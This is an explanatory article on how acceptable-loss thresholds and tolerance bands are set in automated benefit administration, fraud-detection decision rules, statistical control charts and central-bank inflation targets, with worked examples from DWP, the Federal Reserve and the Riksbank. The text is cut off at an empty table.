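# Acceptable-loss thresholds in automated social and economic management

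## What is an acceptable-loss threshold?

An acceptable-loss threshold is the largest deviation, error or harm that a system's rules allow before someone must act or explain. Large public systems need to set such thresholds in advance because none of them runs without error. An agency that pays benefits by computer expects to pay some claims wrongly, exam regulators expect grades to move a little from year to year, and central banks expect inflation to miss its target in most months.

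Losses within the threshold are "acceptable" in the sense that nobody has to account for their total. A woman whose claim is among the tolerated errors may still be short of a month's rent, and she may well win an appeal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes its definition from the study of industrial risk, where a risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable level of *estimated* risk. Officials compare the threshold with a measurement, which can be wrong.

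For example, an imaginary office handles 100,000 claims a month by computer and aims for 3% wrong payments, or 3,000 claims. A payment is wrong if the claimant gets too much, too little, or nothing when something was due. If the figure goes above 5%, the office's director must report to a minister. The 3% is the office's stability target, the value it tries to hold. The 5% is its trigger, the measured value at which a stated response becomes due. Everything up to 5% is the tolerance band, where a deviation requires no response. The band has no lower limit because a month with only 1% wrong is not a problem, though an auditor might question whether the office had checked thoroughly for errors.

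### The five choices behind the numbers

The office had to choose what to measure before it could choose a number. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, uses several measures. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, the main one is the share of spending that the department overpays or underpays. It also reports the share of claims with at least one error and the share that end up overpaid or underpaid, so a claim with two errors that cancel out should count in the first figure but not the second. These measures can give very different results. If the invented office pays £500 per claim on average and gets 3,000 claims wrong by £10 each, the errors affect 3% of its claims but amount to 0.06% of its spending.

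Most of these figures are also estimates. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that the department samples five or six benefits a year and carries old rates forward for the others. For benefits it has never measured, it assumes a rate, usually that of a similar benefit. Sometimes the measure is a proxy for the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that thresholds for the most advanced AI models are based on what a model can do, which stands in for how likely and how severe the harm would be.

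The next step is to set a target. Every extra check costs money and delays payment to people who are owed it, so a target of 3% rather than zero reflects a judgement about how much checking is worth the expense and delay. DWP overpaid 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024-25, or £9.5 billion, and underpaid 0.4%, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. It plans to reduce overpayments to 2.8% by 2028-29, which MPs called not ambitious enough, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*. The 2.8% target covers only overpayments, so the department could meet it in a year when underpayments rose.

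A calculation could perhaps settle part of the argument between the department and the MPs, since an economist can estimate what another thousand inspectors would cost and recover. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) holds that science can inform the choice of a threshold by tracing causes and effects, but that the acceptable level itself is a normative and political decision. That seems right for the rest of the argument, where someone has to weigh a pound lost to the Treasury against a pound that never reached a claimant.

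The width of the band is a separate choice from the target. Two offices can both aim for 3%, while one tolerates up to 3.5% and the other up to 8%. A narrow band produces false alarms, in which the director reports to the minister because of a chance bad month, while a wide one can hide drift, a sustained movement away from the target, for a long time. Statisticians have formulas for balancing these two risks, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

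The invented office has one trigger, at the edge of the band, but many real systems have more than one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports two thresholds for British nuclear plants. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, regulators need a further test, such as whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The invented office could similarly start an internal review at 4% and involve the minister at 5%. It would also have to specify whether one month above a threshold is enough to act on.

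Last, someone must respond, and the rules must say who and how. The Bank of England's rate-setters must send the Chancellor an open letter when inflation is more than one percentage point from target. In British benefits, the head of the National Audit Office qualifies his audit opinion when fraud and error are material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that successive heads had done so for 37 years in a row, except for the State Pension. This has kept the problem on the public record but has not brought fraud and error below the material level, partly because the auditor who must respond does not run the payments.

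Companies and ministries often use other words for these parts. The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) defines risk appetite as the level of risk an organisation *aims* to operate with, and risk tolerance as the level it is *willing* to operate with. The invented office has an appetite of 3% and a tolerance of 5%. According to the guidance, people often use the two terms interchangeably. This is a problem because an office that treats its tolerance as its aim will eventually operate at 5%.

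### A limit on totals and a threshold on one case

"No more than 5% wrong" is a limit on the month's claims taken together. A decision threshold applies to each claim separately. A program scores the claim, and the office acts if the score is above some value *x*. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes a system of this kind, a machine-learning model that DWP has used since May 2022 to flag possibly fraudulent claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

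The two interact, and the result depends on which errors the office counts. Suppose 5,000 of the invented office's 100,000 claims come from people who are not entitled to anything, and the office refuses every claim that scores above 0.8. This stops 2,500 of the 5,000 but also turns away 500 people who were entitled. The month's errors are the 2,500 bad claims that got through plus the 500 wrongful refusals. The total is 3,000, which is exactly the office's target.

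Now the director, under pressure over fraud, lowers *x* to 0.6. Refusals stop 3,500 of the bad claims and turn away 4,000 entitled people.

| | *x* = 0.8 | *x* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims paid | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Entitled people refused | 500 | 4,000 |
| All errors, share of claims | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Overpayments only, share of claims | 2.5% | 1.5% |

On the full count, the office has crossed its trigger and the minister gets a report. An office that counted only overpayments would consider the same result a success. Statisticians call the two kinds of mistake Type I and Type II errors, and no setting of *x* removes both unless the scores separate the claims perfectly. The limit on totals leaves whoever sets *x* to decide which kind the office should prefer. In many offices this will be a technical team that has never met the minister.

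### Three meanings of a range

A band from 0% to 5%, or from 1% to 3% for inflation, is an incomplete instruction because it leaves out what the people in charge should do while the figure is inside it. In January 2020, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had a 2% inflation target and was considering whether to put a range around it. A staff memo for the committee that month, *Considerations Regarding Inflation Ranges* by Chung, Doyle and colleagues, separated three things that such a range can mean.

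An *uncertainty range* shows the public how far inflation will deviate from the 2% target even under good policy. Some deviation is unavoidable because policymakers have imperfect knowledge of the economy, shocks occur, and fighting inflation can raise unemployment. The committee continues to aim for 2%.

An *operational range* covers deviations that policymakers intend temporarily. In one of the memo's examples, after a long spell of inflation below 2%, the committee could announce that it would prefer inflation between 2% and 2½% until the average over several years returned to roughly 2%.

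An *indifference range* covers deviation that gets no response. Chung and colleagues wrote this one out as a rule for the interest rate:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,(R^* + 2 + \alpha_Y\, GAP_t + \alpha_\pi\, d_t)$$

Here *R_t* is the interest rate, *R\** is its natural level after inflation, and *GAP_t* is the distance between the economy's output and its capacity. The number γ sets how slowly the rate moves, and the two α's set how strongly it reacts. The key term is *d_t*, which equals inflation minus 2 when inflation is outside the range and zero when it is inside. Inside the range, the interest rate therefore stops reacting to inflation but still reacts to output.

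A reasonable argument for the indifference range is that frequent small changes in interest rates burden everyone who has to interpret them, and correcting a small miss may not justify that burden. The danger is that inflation could stay off target. In a simulation that began with the public expecting inflation 0.2 points below target, Chung and colleagues found that under the indifference rule neither expectations nor inflation ever returned to 2%. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When they added random shocks and ran the model 5,000 times, average inflation was 1.84% with an indifference range of 1% to 3%, compared with 1.87% under an ordinary rule. They also assumed that people form long-run expectations only from past inflation and ignore the announced target, and they say the permanent miss depends on this assumption.

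Confusing the three would matter even if the drift were small, because the public acts on its own reading of the range. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) record that many participants thought an uncertainty range could be mistaken for an indifference range, and so for a lack of commitment to 2% inflation. Inflation had mostly run below target for years. If people thought a new range meant the committee accepted this, they might expect low inflation and help cause it. The worry was reasonable, as within weeks a commentary from the bank BNP Paribas described the uncertainty range as one in which "no action would be warranted" because of measurement noise. That description is close to the definition of an indifference range.

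The invented office can make the same mistake. Suppose its error rate rises from 3% to 4.6% and stays there. The same written rule could lead to three different responses. If the band allows for uncertainty, the sustained rise is evidence that something has changed, and the director should look for the cause, with or without a report. If the office had announced in advance that errors would run at 4% to 5% while it replaced its software, the deviation is intended, and the remaining question is when it will end. If the band means that the office is indifferent to errors within it, nobody acts, and 1,600 more people than planned get a wrong payment every month, which adds up to 19,200 extra wrong payments a year.

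### Degrees of automation

Four quite different arrangements go by the name of an automated system, and people make different decisions in each.

The simplest form is a formula set in law, such as a benefit equal to a fixed sum minus a share of earnings. The legislature has made all the decisions, and a computer only does the sums faster than a clerk could by hand.

Fixed software carries out rules that people wrote by hand. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes what can go wrong when policy becomes code. Programmers make mistakes, and where the policy is vague they have to fill the gap themselves, making policy without authorisation. The program also has no place for facts its designers did not foresee. In one system for allocating home care, an assessor entered "none" under foot problems for a person whose foot problems had led to an amputation.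 Even simple software can do serious harm. The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025) reports that a woman with cerebral palsy had her daily help cut from eight hours to five in 2016, with no explanation except that a nurse's computer had decided it.

With a learned model, a program finds the rule in past cases, either by imitating officials' judgements or by predicting an outcome such as fraud. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the value of *x*, and these choices determine much of what a written rule used to specify.

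An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task with several steps. It might fill in an application, interview the claimant by telephone, or watch payroll data and report changes in income. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* considers much of this technically possible already, while American states lack specific guidance on where agents fit in. Propel is a company with a stake in the answer, but its list usefully shows what an agent would take over.

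In today's systems people still make the five choices behind the threshold. Officials at DWP picked 2.8%, MPs attacked it, and an auditor judges what is material. People's role in individual cases is more mixed. Under United States law, only state employees hired on merit may conduct interviews and determine eligibility and benefit amounts in the federal food-aid programme, SNAP, as the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reminded the states. According to APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), federal guidance of January 2024 required states to have a waiver or a demonstration project for any use of AI in the programme, but let them introduce some simpler automation by giving notice of a major change. The guidance on staffing is changing. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) went out to the states in May 2026, after the federal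 personnel office revised its own guidance on merit staffing.

Elsewhere, software mostly sorts cases for people to decide. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review. In Britain, DWP had one machine-learning model in use by October 2025 and four more in development or testing. A spokesperson said of the model for Universal Credit advances that "real people always make the final call" (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That can be true even if a good deal is left to the model, because an official who reviews flagged claims makes the final call only on those above *x*.

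## How is the width of a tolerance band calculated?

The invented office set its trigger at 5% without giving a reason. It could have calculated the width, but the method would depend on why it tolerates errors. If the monthly figure varies by chance, the width should be based on the size of that variation. If corrections are expensive, it should be based on their cost. For a single claim, which the office must either pay or refuse, the threshold depends on how bad a wrong payment or a wrong refusal would be.

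### Chance variation

The office cannot check 100,000 claims a month by hand. Suppose its auditors draw 1,000 at random and count the wrong ones. With a true error rate of 3% they should find about 30, but in a given month they might find 24 or 37. The standard error measures this scatter. For a true rate *p* and a sample of *n* claims it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.0054$$

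or 0.54 percentage points.

Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised the control chart in the 1920s to tell this kind of scatter from a real change in a factory's output. The office would plot each month's figure on such a chart and draw limits three standard errors above and below the centre. The upper limit is then 3% plus three times 0.54 percentage points, or about 4.6%, and the lower is about 1.4%. The limits are set at three standard errors because 99.7% of sample proportions fall within that distance of the mean, according to an open textbook from eCampusOntario. A statistics textbook from the University of Auckland lists error rates in handling insurance claims, a case close to the office's, among the things such charts can monitor.

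Using three standard errors is only a convention. According to *PCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the widely used statistics program SAS, three is the default, but users can instead choose a probability of false alarm and let the program set the limits. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates that limits of three standard errors produce a false alarm once in 370 samples on average. With monthly samples, that is about once in 31 years.

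A smaller sample makes it much more likely that the figure will cross the trigger by chance. If the auditors check only 200 claims, the standard error grows to 1.21 points and the 5% trigger is only 1.66 standard errors above the true rate. The bell-curve approximation then predicts a chance crossing in roughly one month in twenty. An exact count gives about one in 25, because the auditors would have to find at least 11 errors. If the trigger were "5% or more" rather than "above 5%", ten errors would be enough and the chance would double to about 8%. Even at one in 25, the director has a 40% chance of sending the minister at least one needless report a year. Sampling error also affects the error rates that the United States government estimates for each state's food-aid programme.

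Control limits describe how much an office's error rate normally varies, even if that rate is unacceptably high. An office that gets 12% of its payments wrong every month has control limits of 8.9% and 15.1%. Manufacturers therefore set separate limits, which the Auckland textbook calls specification limits, to mark what a customer will accept. The width of the control limits also depends on how many claims the auditors can afford to check. If they checked 10,000 a month, the upper limit for an office with a 3% error rate would fall to 3.5%, even if tolerance for errors stayed the same.

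The calculation also assumes that claims go wrong independently. A software fault that affects everyone who moved house in March produces hundreds of errors at once, so the real scatter can be much wider than the formula gives.

### The cost of a correction

Now suppose the office always knows its true error rate, which moves up or down each month by a random amount with variance *s*². A correction, such as retraining staff or rewriting software, costs *c* and immediately returns the rate to 3%. Until then, a deviation of *d* points costs *k* times *d*² a month, so a two-point deviation costs four times as much as a one-point deviation. The office has to choose *h*, the distance from 3% at which it makes a correction.

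A narrow band means frequent corrections. The variance of a random walk grows by *s*² a month, so the rate takes *h*²/*s*² months on average to wander from the centre to the edge, and the office pays for *s*²/*h*² corrections a month. A wide band means larger deviations. Because each correction returns the rate to the centre, the rate spends more time near the centre than near the edges, and its average squared deviation works out at *h*²/6. The total monthly cost is therefore

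$$\frac{c\,s^2}{h^2} + \frac{k\,h^2}{6}$$

The cheapest width is where the slope of this expression is zero:

$$-\frac{2cs^2}{h^3} + \frac{kh}{3} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \left(\frac{6cs^2}{k}\right)^{1/4}$$

Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello's *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (2010) gives the same formula for a firm deciding when to change a price. Alvarez and his coauthors credit it to Dixit's *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991), which covers decisions that are costly to reverse and the range in which doing nothing is best. The formula is an approximation that works best when the cost of acting is small.

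Suppose a correction costs £500,000, the rate moves by about 0.2 points a month (so *s*² is 0.04), and a one-point deviation costs £120,000 a month. Then *h* is exactly one point. The office acts at 2% and 4%, about once every 25 months, and spends an average of £20,000 a month on corrections. Deviations cost it another £20,000 a month. These two amounts are always equal at the best width, so a manager can use them as a rough test of an existing band. If corrections cost far more than deviations, the band is too narrow.

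Now suppose new software cuts the cost of a correction a hundredfold, to £5,000. Because *h* varies with the fourth root of this cost, it shrinks by a factor of only about 3.2, to about a third of a point, and the office makes corrections ten times as often. For the same reason, even a trivial cost of acting justifies a noticeable band. Automation should therefore narrow tolerance bands, but proportionally much less than it cuts the cost of corrections.

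Measuring its error rate costs the office money. Alvarez and colleagues add this cost to the model, and the best policy then also sets when to check. The firm can wait a long time to check again after a reading near the centre of the band, but it should check sooner after a reading just inside the edge. Surveys fit the idea that checking and acting are separate decisions. The median firm in the euro area reviewed its prices a little under three times a year but changed them about once.

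The monthly check also has to be accurate enough for the width of the band. With a sample of 1,000 claims, an office whose true rate is 3% would get a reading above 4% about one month in thirty and spend £500,000 on an unnecessary correction. To put the 4% edge three standard errors above the true rate, the auditors would have to check about 2,600 claims a month.

The hardest part is finding *c* and *k*. In *"Wait-and-See" Monetary Policy*, Lei and Tseng (2019) applied the model to central banks, assuming that a bank incurs a fixed cost whenever it changes its interest rate. Their formula has a 12 where this one has a 6 only because they halve the loss. In their memo to the Federal Reserve, Chung and colleagues cited this work as a formal case in which an indifference range is the best policy.

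The model matched past interest rates slightly better than the Taylor rule, a standard formula in which the rate moves continuously with inflation and output. Its mean squared error was 2.04 against 2.17 for the United States, and 1.11 against 1.20 for Canada. But nobody had measured the cost of changing a rate, so Lei and Tseng chose the value that reproduced how long rates had actually stayed unchanged. That value was about ten times as high for Canada as for the United States. They attribute the cost to the difficulty of making decisions in committee, but it is hard to believe that this difficulty is ten times as great in Canada. An agency could likewise choose a value of *c* that justifies whatever band it already has.

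For a benefits office, *k* is even harder to find than *c*. Corrections appear in the office's accounts, but much of the harm from a wrong payment falls on claimants and never appears there. If the office counts only a sixteenth of the harm, its band will be twice as wide as it should be, and the true total cost will be slightly more than double the minimum. The formula also treats 2% as just as bad as 4%. This suits inflation, but for payment errors it makes sense only if a low rate means the office is spending too much on checks.

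Greater volatility has opposing effects on the best width. A larger *s* favors a wider band, because the rate would reach the edges of a narrow one too often. But Lei, Lu and Kasa (2022), in *"Wait and See" or "Fear of Floating"?*, a study of China's exchange rate, found that greater volatility also causes larger swings in people's welfare, which is a reason for a tighter band. Chung and colleagues advised that if the Federal Reserve announced a range, it should also tell the public that the range might need revising as the volatility of shocks changed.

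### The cost of a wrong decision

For a single claim, the calculation starts from the probability *p* that the claim is fraudulent. If the office refuses it, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it has turned away someone entitled to the money, a false positive. If it pays, there is a *p* chance that it has paid a fraudster, a false negative. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Refusal is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*(false positive) is less than *p* × *C*(false negative), which means when

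$$p > \frac{C(\text{false positive})}{C(\text{false positive}) + C(\text{false negative})}$$

The calculation assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office should refuse a claim only when the probability that the claimant is ineligible is above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The threshold can also be low. In a chemotherapy example from *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so doctors should treat once the probability of cancer reaches 20%. For payments, the threshold can depend on the amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets it by dividing a fixed cost by the size of the transfer, so a bank would treat a €1,000 transfer as fraudulent even if the probability of fraud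 were only 10%. *FraudFox* (2026) derives a similar rule for online orders from the dollar costs of false alarms, missed frauds and investigations.

Those are costs to the bank or the seller. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to the customer whose rent payment it has stopped, nine times out of ten for no good reason. A benefits agency also has to choose whose losses to count. A wrongful refusal may mean eviction for the claimant and an hour of an appeals officer's time for the agency, or even a saving if the claimant never appeals. An agency that considered only its own budget could honestly arrive at a threshold well below 0.5.

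The people affected are those who score between the two thresholds. Suppose 1,000 claimants score 0.7 and the scores are accurate, so 700 of them are committing fraud and 300 are entitled to their money. If the agency treats both mistakes as equally bad, it compares 300 wrongful refusals with 700 wrongful payments and refuses everyone. If it treats a wrongful refusal as nine times as bad, it compares 2,700 with 700 and pays everyone. With the same model and evidence, whether 300 people get their benefit depends on a ratio that someone set. Using one threshold for all claimants can also produce very different error rates in different groups.

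The ratio often has little evidence behind it. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for detecting bank fraud, counts a missed fraud as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but describes this as "an explicit experimental assumption" and not an estimate of what banks lose. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) handles this uncertainty better. It concerns software that decides whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or out of sequence, and it sets out in advance a series of ratios from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.1. Readers can at least see how much the threshold depends on the ratio, though the results still have to use one ratio, in this case 0.5.

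The formula also needs true probabilities, and a program's scores may not be true probabilities. When the director lowered *x* from 0.8 to 0.6, the office refused another 4,500 claims, of which only 1,000 were fraudulent. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore meant a 22% chance of fraud. With equal costs, the formula sets the threshold at 0.5, but lowering it even to 0.6 nearly doubled the office's mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) cites earlier research which found that the link between costs and the best threshold does not always hold in practice.

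A safer method is to try every possible threshold on past cases with known outcomes, add up the losses from the mistakes, and keep the threshold with the smallest total. *SecureBank* does this and then tests the chosen threshold on new cases. Sometimes the best choice is for the software not to act at all. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) varied how heavily it counted wrongly flagging an honest edit against missing a vandal. Once a wrong flag counted more than 30 times as much, the best threshold in the data was 1, the top of the scale, and the classifier no longer separated good edits from bad.

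### Slow drift

A Shewhart chart is good at detecting sudden, large changes. If the office's true error rate jumped from 3% to 4.6%, a monthly sample of 1,000 would cross the upper limit about half the time, and the director would know within two months on average. The chart is worse at detecting small changes because it uses each month's figure alone. Five years of readings slightly above 3% would never set it off if each stayed below 4.6%.

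The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the deviations up. Let *z* be the month's deviation from 3%, measured in standard errors. The office keeps a running total *S*:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

It raises the alarm when *S* exceeds 5. Subtracting ½ each month stops ordinary noise from building up. The total can never fall below zero, so a run of good months cannot offset later bad ones. If the true rate rose by one standard error, to 3.54%, and every reading matched it exactly, the total would grow by ½ a month and pass 5 in the eleventh month.

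*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of samples that each chart needs. The left-hand column of this table converts its results to the office's sample of 1,000:

| Rise in the true error rate | In standard errors | Shewhart chart, months to alarm | CUSUM chart, months to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.27 points | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
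| 0.54 points | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 1.08 points | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 1.62 points | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A rise of 0.54 points means 540 more wrong payments a month. On average, the office makes nearly 24,000 of these extra payments before the Shewhart chart gives an alarm, compared with about 5,600 before the CUSUM chart does. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, quoting a 1976 paper, says that a cumulative chart designed to detect a one-sigma shift does so about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, which is almost the same ratio.

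The CUSUM chart does this with fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart, whereas most ways of making a chart more sensitive also make it less reliable. For example, some factories add warning rules to a Shewhart chart, such as acting on seven readings in a row on one side of the centre. These rules catch small shifts sooner but cause many more false alarms. The CUSUM chart is a little slower to detect very large changes, so many users run both charts, according to the textbook.

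The ½ is half the size of the shift the office wants to detect quickly, so someone still has to judge that a rise of one standard error matters and a smaller one can wait. After a correction, the office can start the total at 2.5 instead of zero, in case the correction did not work. This cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard error from 10.4 samples to 6.35, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 samples.

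### Resetting the baseline

Both charts measure deviation from a centre line, so they can fail to show drift at all if that line moves too. Suppose the office's error rate rises by 0.3 points a year and the office measures it exactly. With a fixed trigger at 5%, the director has to report to the minister in the seventh year. But if every January the office resets the centre line to last year's rate and puts the trigger two points above it, the rate never comes close to the trigger. After ten years the director has not had to report, although the rate has doubled to 6% and the office is making 3,000 more wrong payments a month than when it started.

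A CUSUM chart does not solve this if the office restarts it each year. The chart takes 38 months on average to detect a rise of half a standard error, but the office resets the total to zero after 12 months and adopts the higher rate as the baseline.

This can happen even when no one means to hide anything. According to the documentation for SigmaZone, another statistics program, the centre line is the average of the baseline samples unless the user supplies a known value. SAS has a similar default. If an analyst updates the baseline with recent data and keeps the default, the centre line becomes the office's recent average instead of its target.

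There are good reasons to reset a baseline. Parliament may change the rules of a benefit, a recession may bring in claimants with more complicated lives, or auditors may start counting a new kind of mistake. A centre line from ten years ago would then set off constant alarms about changes everyone already knows about, and staff would learn to ignore the alarms. The office can keep two lines instead. One is updated with recent results and helps staff notice sudden changes. The other stays at 3% until someone with the authority to change it does so openly and gives a reason.

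Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, makes a more general argument for a fixed reference. In automated systems that run continuously and respond to their own effects, harm can build up through steps that each comply with the rules. Basir therefore defines drift as movement relative to a fixed region of acceptable states, and wants monitors to track how close a system is to leaving it. He also argues that if an unacceptable state is reachable at all, neither a well-chosen objective nor oversight after the fact can guarantee that the system will never reach it. This argument concerns guarantees over unlimited time, so an office cannot use it to estimate how far its error rate will move in the next five years. The office still needs samples and a chart for that.

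Those samples matter more with a learned model, because its performance can drift while its code stays the same. A fraud model trained on claims from 2022 may do badly on claims from 2026, when rents, jobs and fraudsters' methods have changed. The office could also use a CUSUM chart here to track the difference between the monthly fraud rate that the model predicts and the rate that investigators find. For this, investigators need a random sample of all claims, including those that scored below *x*. If they open only the files that the model flags, they will learn about its false alarms but not about the fraud it has started to miss.

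## How do central banks choose an inflation target and a range around it?

Under inflation targeting, a central bank announces the yearly rise in prices that it wants and adjusts its interest rate to reach it. When inflation is too high, the bank raises the rate, which makes borrowing cost more. Households and firms then spend less, and prices rise more slowly. New Zealand adopted the first explicit target in 1990, and most rich countries followed. Their experience is the best public record of a tolerance band in use. It shows that a bank must make many decisions before anyone can tell whether it is on target, starting with which prices to count.

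### Which prices to count

Headline inflation covers everything households buy. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing for reasons interest rates cannot affect. Nearly all central banks with an inflation target use a headline index. According to Chung and colleagues, they choose it because the public knows it, it covers the cost of living, and statisticians publish it monthly and rarely revise it.

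Headline inflation also varies much more than core inflation. In the United States between 1992 and 2018, its standard deviation was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for core. If both had averaged 2% and followed a bell curve, headline inflation would have been outside a range of 1% to 3% in about 18% of years, and core inflation in fewer than 2%. A central bank that targeted core inflation would rarely have to explain a miss, but its target would exclude food and fuel, which households have to buy.

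Including energy prices in the inflation measure can determine whether a central bank has to explain a missed target. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2% target. In one such letter, Bailey (2026) reported that inflation had reached 3.3% in March after war in the Middle East restricted oil and gas shipments. Energy directly contributed 0.3 points, so without it inflation would have been about 3.0% and the letter might not have been required. But energy was only part of the problem, since the price of services had risen by 4.5%.

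Whether a central bank has hit its target can depend on which price index is used. *How tolerant should inflation-targeting central banks be?* (Andersson and Jonung, 2017) gives three figures for Sweden in 2015, when the country's central bank, the Riksbank, was targeting 2% inflation on the consumer price index. Inflation was 0.0% on that index, 0.9% on the same index with mortgage interest rates held fixed, and 1.9% on an index of everything the economy produces.

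Mortgage interest was a particular problem because when the Riksbank raised its rate to bring inflation down, mortgage payments rose and pushed the index up. In 2017 it switched to the version with fixed interest rates. Andersson and Jonung think a tolerance band helps when indices disagree because it lets a bank respond to prices that its official index misses. That is true, but a bank with three indices and a wide band could nearly always find an index that was on target. A Bank of England staff paper, *Inflation composition and monetary stabilization* (2026), examines when the index that measures the cost of living should also guide policy.

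### Why 2%

There are two common reasons to set an inflation target above zero. The first is that measured inflation tends to be slightly too high, because statisticians cannot fully allow for improvements in the quality of goods. This is one reason the Swiss National Bank accepts inflation of up to 2%. The second is that a central bank needs room to cut its interest rate in a recession. If the natural rate is 1% after inflation, a 2% target means a normal interest rate of about 3%, so the bank can cut by three percentage points before reaching zero. With a 4% target, it could cut by five. Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, raised the possibility of a 4% target in 2010 for this reason.

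These arguments support a low positive target, but not 2% in particular over 1.5% or 3%. The history of Sweden's target suggests that imitation strongly influenced the choice. On 19 November 1992, speculators forced the Riksbank to abandon its fixed exchange rate. It telephoned the Bank of Canada the same day, and a Canadian delegation arrived within a week. Early in 1993 the Riksbank announced a target of 2%, plus or minus one percentage point, copied from Canada. Outside experts had advised a lower target, but according to Andersson and Jonung, the Riksbank's staff thought this was the strictest one that people would believe after the inflation of the 1970s and 1980s.

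Other countries chose different targets. Davig and Foerster (2022), in *Communicating Monetary Policy Rules*, list those in force in 2021. The target was 2% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, 2.5% in Poland, 3% in Mexico, 4% in India and 8% in Ghana.

So the target is partly arbitrary, but changing it after people have signed contracts that depend on it makes some of them richer and others poorer. Suppose a lender makes a ten-year loan at a fixed rate, expecting 2% inflation, and the government then raises the target to 3%. The final repayment will buy about 9% less than both sides expected, a loss to the lender and an equal gain to the borrower. A government might still decide that the extra room to cut interest rates is worth it, but it would have to justify that transfer.

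### How wide a range

Andersson and Jonung found few studies that calculate the width of the band around an inflation target. They say policymakers have mostly set it by expedience, past experience and the example of other central banks. The band usually extends one or two percentage points either side of the target, and poorer countries tend to have wider bands. India allows two points either side, and Rwanda three.

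Sweden's band of one point either side of its 2% target was far too narrow: between 1995 and 2010, inflation was outside it about half the time. If the misses had followed a bell curve around 2%, that would imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Inflation would then have fallen outside a band of two points either side about 18% of the time. A band of three points either side, from −1% to 5%, would have contained inflation about 96% of the time, but a range that wide would have done little to reassure the public.

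In May 2010 the Riksbank dropped the band as obsolete, arguing that the public now understood that inflation varies and that misses had not disturbed long-run inflation expectations. Andersson and Jonung interpret the decision as an unannounced widening of the band, because inflation could now stray further from the target without the Riksbank clearly breaking its commitment. However, in a passage that Davig and Foerster quote, Andersson and Jonung say that critics began to treat any departure from exactly 2.0% as a failure.

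Jonung had recommended a band of two points either side of the target, but in September 2017 the Riksbank brought back its range of 1% to 3% and called it a "variation band". Its governor, Stefan Ingves, said the bank would always aim for 2%, whether inflation was inside or outside the band. The Riksbank has to explain itself further when inflation is outside. The change of index should have removed some of the old misses, since mortgage interest no longer counted.

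Past volatility can be a poor guide to the future, as it was in Britain. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than one point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. Yet ten years passed before a governor had to write the first letter, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). By September 2026, however, inflation had been above 2% in all but three months of the previous five years, according to The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder to leave rates*. Formulas for the width of a band assume that the size of shocks stays roughly the same, which was not the case in Britain.

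### Just inside and just outside the edge

A band also affects how a bank sets its interest rate. For their simulations of an indifference range, Chung and colleagues put numbers into the rule given earlier:

$$R_t = 0.85\,R_{t-1} + 0.15\,(R^* + 2 + GAP_t + 1.5\,d_t)$$

Each quarter the bank moves its rate *R* 15% of the way towards the value in brackets. *R\** is again the natural rate after inflation, and *GAP* is the distance between output and capacity. Outside the range, *d* is inflation minus 2. Inside it, *d* does not depend on current inflation and shrinks by a fifth each quarter, so the response to an earlier miss fades gradually. Suppose the range is 1% to 3%, the natural rate is 1%, the economy is at capacity, and inflation has been at 2% for so long that the bank's rate is 3% and *d* is zero. Inflation then rises to one of the two values in the table.

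| Inflation | Ordinary rule: next quarter | Ordinary rule: eventually | With the range: next quarter | With the range: eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
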